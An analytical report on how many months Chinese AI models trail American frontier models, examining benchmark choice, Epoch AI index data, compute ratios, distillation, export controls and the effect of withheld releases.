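Contamination probably explains only part of the four-month difference. The private benchmarks are also different tests from the public ones. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where the lag was longest, were private, so we can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject. The public group includes old, easy tests such as MMLU, on which developers reported many of the scores.

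CAISI's results raise the same doubt. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on the two unpublished tests, but also by 14 points on hacking challenges adapted from a public website. If secrecy alone explained the gap, V4 Pro should have done better on the hacking challenges.

Two other problems may inflate the lag measured on private tests. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Also, the first model to cross a threshold has often had some luck, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because evaluators usually test more of them than open ones.

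The evidence that published tests give shorter lags than unpublished ones is good, because the LessWrong post found the difference across 17 benchmarks. CAISI's results fit that pattern but add only a little evidence, since ARC-AGI-2, one of CAISI's two unpublished tests, is among the 17. The evidence that contamination causes most of the difference is much weaker.

### Effort and cost

A test score depends on both the model and the evaluator's skill in running it. Better instructions, tools and settings can raise the score, and a higher token limit gives the model longer to work. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, which would make the measured lag a little too long. The token limit seems to have mattered less. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, on a larger set of 96 tasks, each open model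 still matched the same closed models.

Most evaluators give every model the same number of tokens, which ignores price. On AISI's simulated network, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker or a company with a fixed budget could give V4 Pro many more attempts than Opus 4.5, so a comparison at equal cost would probably give a shorter lag than one at equal tokens. AISI didn't run that comparison, so we can't say how much shorter.

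DeepSeek's price advantage also depends on which American model it is compared with. Opus 4.5 was an expensive flagship, but CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that scored 749 on its Elo scale against V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek was therefore selling an older American flagship's ability for a small fraction of its price, but OpenAI was selling nearly the same ability for about the same price as DeepSeek.

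### Open-weight models and Chinese models

AISI and the LessWrong analysis compared open-weight models with closed ones, whereas CAISI and Bloomberg Intelligence compared Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons can give different lags because open-weight models and Chinese models only partly overlap. Journalists often treat the comparisons as the same because the best open models are now mostly Chinese.

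The LessWrong post measures the difference by repeating its analysis with Chinese open models only. From July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, the results were almost the same as for all open models. Before then, the Chinese lag was notably longer. Using open-weight figures from 2023 or early 2024 as estimates for China therefore makes Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they were.

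For 2026, the open-weight lag is more likely to overstate the Chinese lag than to understate it. AISI tested two open models, both Chinese, but no closed Chinese model. A better closed model would have shortened the Chinese lag without changing the open-weight lag. The size of the error depends on how good China's closed models are. Open-weight tests from May 2026, for example, left out Qwen3.7-Max, then China's best model on Epoch AI's index.

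## Whether the lag has been stable

According to the popular claim, the Chinese lag stays roughly the same from one result to the next. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it has averaged six or seven months since September 2024, with individual lags ranging from about four to eight months. These lags are too few to rule out a slow drift in either direction. The lag is harder to judge after August 2026, because the tests changed in the ranking that journalists quote most often.

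### Epoch AI's series

Every model to top the ECI since 2023 has come from an American developer, if we count Google DeepMind as American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and Epoch AI gives a range of four to 14 months. The table behind those figures ends in December 2025.

To pair the models, Epoch AI first lists each model that had its country's highest score at release. It drops the first model on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because both were probably behind the true frontier. For each day, it then takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

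DeepSeek-V2 had the longest lag. In May 2024 it became the first Chinese model to match GPT-4, almost 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Three other lags, calculated from the table's scores and dates, were about four months: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 after o1-mini, and the July 2025 version of Qwen3 after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The longest Chinese lag was in matching GPT-4, which other American companies were also slow to match, and later lags were shorter. In Epoch AI's rescored table of September 2026, DeepSeek-V2 falls just short of GPT-4, and the first Chinese model to match it is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, after 14.8 months. By the same rule, Anthropic took 11.6 months, Google 14.0 and Meta 16.3. Because Google took nearly as long as Alibaba, the long lag is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese weakness in 2023, and the shorter lags since then are weak evidence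 that China has overcome one.

### The series through August 2026

We can use the September 2026 table to extend the series by eight months. For each American model that set a record from September 2024 onwards, the table below gives the first Chinese model to score no more than one point below it and the time between the two releases. We calculated these lags from Epoch AI's scores and dates; Epoch AI did not publish them.

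| American record | Released | First Chinese match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking (July 2025) | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7.8 |
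| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none by 1 September | at least 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | none by 1 September | at least 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | none by 1 September | at least 2.8 |

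These lags are forward-looking, so their average needn't match Epoch AI's backward-looking seven months exactly.

### Three meanings of "stable"

The lag could be called stable if its average stays constant, if individual lags stay close to that average, or if they show no trend. Lags can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, lags that alternated between one month and eleven would have a constant average and no trend, but using the average to predict the next lag would give an error of five months.

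The average lag has barely moved. The ten completed lags average 6.0 months, or 6.5 if we drop the one-point tolerance and require the Chinese model to score at least as high. We can also measure, on each day, how long ago the American model matched by the best Chinese model was released. This averages 6.3 months for 2025 and 7.3 months for January to August 2026, or 6.9 and 7.5 without the tolerance. The choice of tolerance therefore changes the average about as much as the choice of year.

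The ten lags vary fairly little, with a standard deviation of 1.3 months. A prediction of six months every time would have been within two months of the actual lag in nine of the ten cases. Half of the lags were shorter than six months, the low end of the popular six-to-twelve-month range, and none came near twelve.

The trend in the lag is unclear. A straight line fitted to the ten lags rises by 1.2 months a year, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 0.6 months a year to a rise of 3.0. The data are consistent with a lag that grows by two months a year and with one that shrinks slightly.

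Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the ten lags as independent evidence. They depend on only eight Chinese releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, because Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each ended two lags. With so few cases, a lag shrinking by a month a year would probably go unnoticed, even though it would disappear in about six years at that rate.

Although the sample is small, the measured lag didn't depend on one exceptional laboratory, at least in the summer of 2026. If Moonshot had never released Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Flash would have matched GPT-5.2 Pro on 31 July, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max would have matched GPT-5.3 Codex on 2 August. Both lags would have been about two weeks longer.

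### Lags that have not finished

The average of 6.0 months leaves out the three American models that no Chinese model had matched by 1 September. This makes the average too low, because short lags can be counted sooner than long ones.

Suppose half of all lags last four months and half last twelve, and that American developers set a new record every month. An analyst who looks at the past year's records will find many completed four-month lags but no completed twelve-month ones. The completed lags will average four months, while the true average is eight. Studying a longer period reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

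The same bias distorts trends. A recent American model can have a completed lag only if a Chinese developer matched it quickly, so a chart of completed lags will tend to dip at its right-hand end even if the actual lag hasn't changed. Based on the table above, such a chart would include GPT-5.3 Codex, with a lag of 5.3 months, but omit GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out four weeks later and had already gone unmatched for longer than that.

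Medical researchers face this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each unfinished case as lasting at least as long as it has so far and leaves it out of the calculation beyond that point. Applying this method to the thirteen lags in the table raises the average only from 6.0 to 6.1 months, because none of the unfinished lags was unusually long on 1 September.

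The small correction depends on the three unfinished lags turning out like the others, which they may not. Kimi K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so a slightly better Chinese model would have ended that lag. If no Chinese model had done so by late November, the lag would have reached 8.7 months, longer than any completed one in the table. Epoch AI's scores stop in August, so they don't show whether one did.

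Counting backward day by day avoids most of this bias because it includes days when Chinese developers make no visible progress. That is a good reason to prefer the 2025 and 2026 averages of 6.3 and 7.3 months to the average of completed lags.

### A shorter lag without catching up

A lag in months can also shrink because the frontier speeds up, even if the follower gains no points on the leader. A gap of 8 points equals a lag of 16 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models, but about 7 months at the 14 points a year since September 2024.

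The size of this effect is uncertain. In a separate analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier advanced by 8 points a year until about April 2024 and by 15 points a year after that. The 90 per cent interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the frontier may have sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. If the gap in points stayed fixed, the lag in months would have shrunk by the same factor.

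In the actual scores, the gap in points tripled between June 2024 and April 2026, while the lag in months more than halved. When Alibaba released Qwen2-72B in June 2024, the model was 3.5 points below the best American model, GPT-4o, and almost 15 months behind. On 23 April 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, was 10.7 points below GPT-5.5 Pro but only six and a half months behind.

Slow American progress in 2023 explains much of the change in the lag. In the year after GPT-4 came out, the best American score rose by only 0.3 points and went months without rising at all, so a model slightly worse than GPT-4 in early 2024 was about a year behind. By 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting records every few weeks, and a much larger gap in points meant a much shorter lag.

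Chinese developers still made progress. In November 2023 the best Chinese model, Yi-34B from the start-up 01.AI, was 9.2 points behind GPT-4, and by June 2024 the gap had narrowed to 3.5 points. After September 2024, Chinese developers had to improve about as fast as American ones to keep the lag at six or seven months.

### July to November 2026

Kimi K3's release on 16 July raised the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index from 153.6 to 157.3 and cut the gap to Claude Fable 5 from 8.9 points to 5.2. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

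A fall from third to ninth can overstate the change, because a rank only counts the models ahead, however small their lead. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was already eighth on the day it came out, because OpenAI alone had five models above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 pushed it down to ninth a week later, but it stayed 5.2 points behind the leader, Fable 5, which no American model in the table had beaten since June. The latest models in that table date from 13 August, so it can't show how far the frontier moved in September.

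The scores on the Artificial Analysis index seem to show a gap that closed by August and then burst open:

| When | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 5 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 60 | 3 |
| Late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

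The April row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The June and August rows come from the news articles *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tom's Hardware reported the November scores.

The rows aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed what the index measured between them. GPT-5.5 had 60 points in April and 55 in June. Kimi K3 had 57 points at its launch and 60 in August, but only 44 on a later version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*. The largest drop was for Alibaba's small model Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison reported at 52 points in August and Tom's Hardware at 20 in November.

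So part of the jump from 3 points to 18 comes from new tests, and part from new American models. To separate them, we would need scores for the August models on the November version. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a later Japanese edition of its Kimi K3 page, lists Kimi K3 as superseded by Kimi K3.1 Pro and gives no index score for K3. Rankings can still be compared across versions. In July only two models ranked above the best Chinese one, while in late November Tom's Hardware found OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all ahead of it.

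The November estimate of nine months is also weaker than it sounds from the headline, because it is a conditional forecast rather than a measurement. Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, then argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could stretch the lag to as much as nine months.

Kimi K3 was 4.9 months behind on its release day, by interpolation, and another 4.3 months had passed by late November. The lag would therefore have been about nine months if Chinese progress had stopped in July. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the meantime, and if that model was clearly better than Kimi K3, the lag was shorter.

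An Epoch AI report cited in the same article put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Neither model appears in Epoch AI's September table, so those scores can't confirm the figure. But the estimate matches the long-run average almost exactly and doesn't support the idea of a sudden collapse in the lag.

### Narrowing, steady or widening

The case for a narrowing lag rests mostly on results from the summer of 2026. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said GLM-5.2 could match the agentic capabilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than three weeks earlier. Kimi K3 followed in July. By scaling01's count, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. It did so without costing more, since Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for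 GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was a bigger change than DeepSeek's breakthrough with R1 in January 2025. It says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue. AISI's finding that the open-weight lag on cybersecurity had shortened since 2025 is consistent with this view.

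The best evidence that the lag has narrowed is that several Chinese companies improved at about the same time, which is less likely to be luck than a single high score. By mid-August, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek each had a model above 155 on Epoch AI's index, a level no Chinese model had reached before July.

The claim about GLM-5.2 is much weaker. The model scored about five points below Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index and nearly six below it on Epoch AI's, so any match was confined to certain tasks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly says that the successor, GLM-5.3, is probably narrower than Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, though it accepts the published benchmark scores as genuine. It adds that buying training data aimed at weak benchmarks is normal industry practice in both America and China.

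The case for a widening lag looks stronger in points than in months. On an average day in 2025, the best Chinese model was 5.4 points below the best American one on Epoch AI's index. From January to August 2026, the average gap was 8.2 points. These averages are again calculated from the September table. The gap varied considerably in 2026, peaking at 10.7 points in late April and May and falling to 5.2 after Kimi K3, slightly below the 2025 average.

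Time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) also suggest that the lag grew during 2025. Epoch AI reprints them from METR, an American research group. DeepSeek-R1's time horizon was 27 minutes in January 2025, three to four months behind the American frontier. Kimi K2 Thinking's was 54 minutes in November, eight to eleven months behind. But METR's interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 25 to 98 minutes, so the lag could be several months shorter or longer. Two models are also a poor basis for a trend, especially when the first is R1, one of the strongest Chinese releases relative to the frontier.

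The lag could also be widening more than public scores show, since Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. This would support a widening lag only if laboratories have come to withhold their best models more often, which outsiders mostly can't check.

The case for a steady lag rests on a longer run of data than the case for a shrinking or growing one, and it doesn't depend on one summer or one change of index. It also explains why the lag keeps seeming to shrink or grow. The lag grows between Chinese releases and drops when a better Chinese model comes out, so even if the average is constant, China seems to be gaining quickly when May is compared with July and falling behind when July is compared with November.

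The two sides' similar rates of progress support this reading. A line fitted to the Chinese records from September 2024 to July 2026 rises 13 points a year, against 14 for the American frontier. The Chinese rate depends somewhat on the starting point, since a line that begins with R1 rises only 11 points a year. With both lines starting in September 2024, the gap would grow by about one point a year, which is less than a month of American progress and too little to detect in two years of releases.

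## What could hold the lag steady or change it

Chinese developers have stayed six or seven months behind for about two years, but that is a weak basis for a forecast unless we know why. The simplest explanation is that they have less computing power, or compute, and so reach each level of performance later.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose performance depends only on effective compute, which is the amount of hardware a developer can use multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year. The follower has the same methods but only 1/k of the hardware, so it is now where the leader was L years ago, when the leader had 1/k of its present effective compute. Since then the leader has grown by a factor of G^L, which must equal k:

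G^L = k

L = ln k / ln G

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the leader has five times the follower's hardware, and each year hardware grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient, then G is 15 and the lag is 1.61 / 2.71 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, so the match with the measured lag is not evidence that the formula is right. They are plausible, though. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, or roughly fourfold a year.

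The lag stays constant as long as k and G do. This requires the follower's hardware to grow as fast as the leader's, but the follower doesn't have to copy anything.

| Leader's hardware advantage (k) | Yearly growth (G) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 7 months |
| 10 | 15 | 10 months |
| 20 | 15 | 13 months |
| 5 | 30 | 6 months |
| 5 | 5 | 12 months |

Each doubling of the hardware ratio k adds about three months to the lag, so even a large change in k changes the lag only modestly. Slower growth lengthens the lag even if the follower's share of the hardware stays the same. This fits the long lags behind GPT-4, during a period when the frontier barely advanced for a year.

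The formula clearly fails for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. A tenfold disadvantage in compute should mean a lag of about ten months, but R1 was at most 4.3 months behind. Laboratories were still working out how to train reasoning models, and doing so brought a much larger gain in efficiency than most innovations do. The formula assumes smooth improvement, so it works badly just after a jump in methods.

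The formula also can't explain why the average gap in points on Epoch AI's index was wider in 2026 than in 2025. If k were constant and every point represented the same multiple of effective compute, the gap would have stayed the same. So either k has grown or some points represent a larger multiple than others.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of k run from about 4 to 100, depending on what people count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and five American companies owned more than 70 per cent. The ratio is about 14, but it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

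ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. Rented chips account for 1.03 million, Chinese-made chips for 0.90 million, legal imports for 0.46 million and smuggled chips for 0.45 million. If American developers could use all the rest, they would have about six times as much as China.

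The estimates of smuggled and rented chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For rented chips, King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, though King thinks the low end is more likely. She also projects that China's own chips will amount to less than 5 per cent of America's in 2026.

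Other comparisons use spending or individual laboratories. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese research team's estimate that China will spend an eighth as much on AI as the United States if only big technology companies' capital spending is counted, or a quarter as much on a wider count. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times the compute of Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of 16 for the two countries as a whole.

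| What is compared | Ratio | Lag if G is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-related spending, in The Korea Times | 4 | 6 months |
| All chips China can use, from ChinaTalk | 6 | 8 months |
| Big companies' capital spending, in The Korea Times | 8 | 9 months |
| Chips owned, from Epoch AI | 14 | 12 months |
| National totals, from 80,000 Hours | 16 | 12 months |
| Chips owned in 2026, projected by King | over 20 | over 13 months |
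| Single laboratories, Lin in eWeek | 10 to 100 | 10 to 20 months |

Most of these lags are longer than the measured one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the same discrepancy from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, while the measured lead is about six and a half. In the formula, halving the lag means taking the square root of k, so Chinese developers perform as if they had a quarter of the American compute rather than a sixteenth. Something is offsetting a factor of about four in their compute disadvantage.

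The true factor may be larger, because research compute matters more here than total compute. Lin said meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of Chinese companies' compute. In 2025, OpenAI had about half of its much larger computing capacity left for research and training.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the lag has been steady because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much. But China's share of legally owned chips has been falling, so if the guess is right, other sources of compute must have made up the difference. Smuggling may be one of them, since Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. A steady lag may therefore depend partly on ways around the export controls that Washington is now trying to close.

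### Published methods, staff and open weights

The formula assumes that the follower learns every method at once and gets no help from the leader's models. To relax this, let d be the time in years that the follower takes to learn a new method, and s the factor by which copying cuts the compute it needs. If methods improve threefold a year:

L = (ln k + d × ln 3 − ln s) / ln G

When G is 15, each month of delay in learning methods adds about 0.4 months to the lag, and each doubling of s shortens the lag by about three months.

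Published methods make d smaller, and so does knowing that something works, because a laboratory can then put its money into one approach with confidence, as the CogView team did after seeing DALL·E. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small group of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information.

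Copying still takes time. If a training run lasts three months, a follower who understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out would be three months behind. This delay could produce a steady lag without any role for k. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a chip shortage should lengthen a lag caused by hardware but leave one caused by copying time about the same.

Learning from other laboratories' work should also reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs. Epoch AI looked for this effect in the accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that both used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The share MiniMax used for final runs was high enough to fit the idea, but Z.ai's was not, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. Clearer evidence would be Chinese laboratories taking less time to match results whose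 methods were published than equally difficult results whose methods were kept secret.

Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs. For example, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. But American companies recruit too, and they pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. To show that staff movement shortens the lag, we would need cases in which a Chinese company started using an unpublished American technique soon after hiring someone who knew it.

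Open weights let laboratories build on a rival's model instead of starting from scratch. Since the best open models are now mostly Chinese, this mainly helps Chinese companies catch up with each other, and American companies can download the same models. Open weights may still help keep China's lag steady by keeping several Chinese companies close behind the best one. If so, after one Chinese laboratory publishes a record-setting model, others should match it within weeks, using parts of its design.

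These forces can help a follower narrow the gap but not take the lead. In an essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, the Shenzhen scholar Huang Ping argues that China is better at scaling up existing technology than at original breakthroughs. This resembles Branwen's picture of a permanent follower, though Huang considers it a strength. DeepSeek's own training methods are evidence against a strong version of this argument. A Chinese method that American laboratories needed months to copy would be stronger evidence.

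### Distillation

Distillation is the most likely source of a large saving, and the most disputed. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times. Anthropic said the same month that suspected distillation campaigns accounted for almost 200 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the campaigns to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has accused people associated with Moonshot of similar conduct.

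Beijing rejected the agencies' claims and said many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot had already told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in keeping cheaper rivals away from their models. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much those exchanges improved anyone's model.

The best evidence on how much distillation helps comes from open experiments, in which researchers had permission to use the stronger model. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model 62.1 and the distilled 7-billion model 49.1. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 97.3, 94.3 and 92.8. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training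 compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA-Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

The savings differ too much between the two tests to give a single value for s. They may help to explain why Chinese models are level with American ones on competition mathematics but months behind elsewhere, although easy tests would produce the same pattern. Weak evidence from Epoch AI suggests a several-fold saving across a broad set of tasks, which is not enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. A laboratory must still train its model by trial and error to make it reason well in many settings.

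The Institute for Progress's figures imply a fourfold saving, which is consistent with that guess. But Heffernan says the institute credits distillation with recovering about half of the 13 months, and he gives no calculation. If that half is the difference between the predicted lead and the measured one, it also includes the effects of published methods, staff movement and any error in the compute ratio.

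American safeguards against distillation now offer a test of how much it affects the lag. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that the safeguards had slowed both companies. One of them said that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. These accounts are anonymous, and Moonshot didn't respond to them. If distillation matters as much as the institute thinks, blocking it should push the lag from six or seven months towards a year. The slowdown should appear first at companies that relied on distillation and in tasks where copying works best.

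### Chips and data centres abroad

Export controls are meant to increase k. According to Time, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that his company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. Chinese chips can't yet make up for the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

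Washington can also make k smaller by allowing chip exports. The council calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would roughly double ChinaTalk's total and shorten the lag by about three months, if American capacity stayed the same. King reports a cap of 75,000 H200s per Chinese customer.

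For several years Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover computing sold as a service. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this route, effective on the 19th. It requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese-headquartered company computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s.

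In three months, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, half of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. A company could rent less than the limit from each of several data centres, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that data centres sharing a workload are counted together.

If China lost all its rented chips and nothing else changed, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million, and the formula would add about two months to the lag. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. If it is right, losing the chips would have a smaller effect. However, KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in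 developing Kimi K3, so ChinaTalk's doubt seems misplaced for at least one leading company.

Moonshot would suffer much more than the national average. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its computing access abroad. Kimi K4 could then slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, but the rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, so it would still need a licence there.

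Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but delayed it. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation and said the computing rule could push the release into 2027. The rule can hardly explain the delay so far, because it took effect only in November and existing suppliers have until mid-February to obtain licences. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which uses an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes it perform like a model three or four times as large, which would be a gain in efficiency if outsiders confirm it.

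A late model lengthens the national lag only if no other Chinese company releases a comparable one in its place. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, so it may depend less on foreign data centres. If the rental rule matters, Moonshot's releases in 2027 should become less frequent or smaller relative to DeepSeek's. If both companies slow down equally, tighter defences against distillation are a more likely cause.

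### Tang Jie's warning

American laboratories can also lengthen the lag by revealing less. Keeping a method secret increases d, and hiding a model's detailed reasoning makes its outputs less useful for training a rival. If a longer lag were due to secrecy, Chinese laboratories would take longer to match results whose methods Americans had kept private, but would match published results as quickly as before.

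eWeek reports that Tang Jie, co-founder and chief AI scientist of Z.ai, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening" because the United States has many models it has not released to the public. Chinese developers have published many of their best systems, so benchmarks show more of China's capabilities than of America's.

Tang was surely right that public tests miss part of the gap, since Anthropic's staff were using an early Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. But the hidden part grows only if American laboratories hold models back for longer than they used to, or improve them faster before release. Tang had no inside view of those laboratories, but his pessimism is somewhat more credible because it was bad publicity for his company, which had just gone public in Hong Kong.

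Private models could also widen the gap by speeding up research. Epoch AI points out that laboratories with more compute can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research, so the gap could grow even if k stayed the same. In April 2026 it thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Dates of first internal use would test Tang's claim directly. If each new American model spent longer in internal use before release while the public lag stayed the same, the real lag would be widening.

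### When American laboratories hold back

In 2026 American laboratories also paused training and shelved releases because of safety concerns. A pause in training slows the real frontier, so Chinese developers who keep working catch up. Shelving a finished model holds back only the public frontier, because the company still has the model. The public lag can shrink this way even if Chinese developers work no faster.

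Suppose the American frontier rises 14 points a year and Chinese developers stay exactly six months behind. Now suppose American companies release nothing for nine months but keep improving their models in private, while Chinese companies release theirs as usual.

| Months since the last American release | Public gap | Public lag | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points | 6 months | 6 months |
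| 3 | 3.5 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | none | none | 6 months |
| 9, just before releases resume | China 3.5 points ahead | none | 6 months |
| 12 | 7 points | 3 months | 6 months |
| 15 | 7 points | 6 months | 6 months |

When American releases pause, the gap in points starts closing immediately. The backward-looking lag stays at six months until a Chinese model equals the last American release, then drops to zero. It remains too short for six months after American releases resume, because the public frontier passes the latest Chinese models only on the day they resume.

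During such a period, newspapers could reasonably report that China had caught up. Even without one, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after Moonshot's and Alibaba's July releases, when the index put Kimi K3 about five months behind. The error could affect policy too. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows. If officials measured that lead by public releases, holding models back would appear to use it up, even if the internal lead stayed the same.

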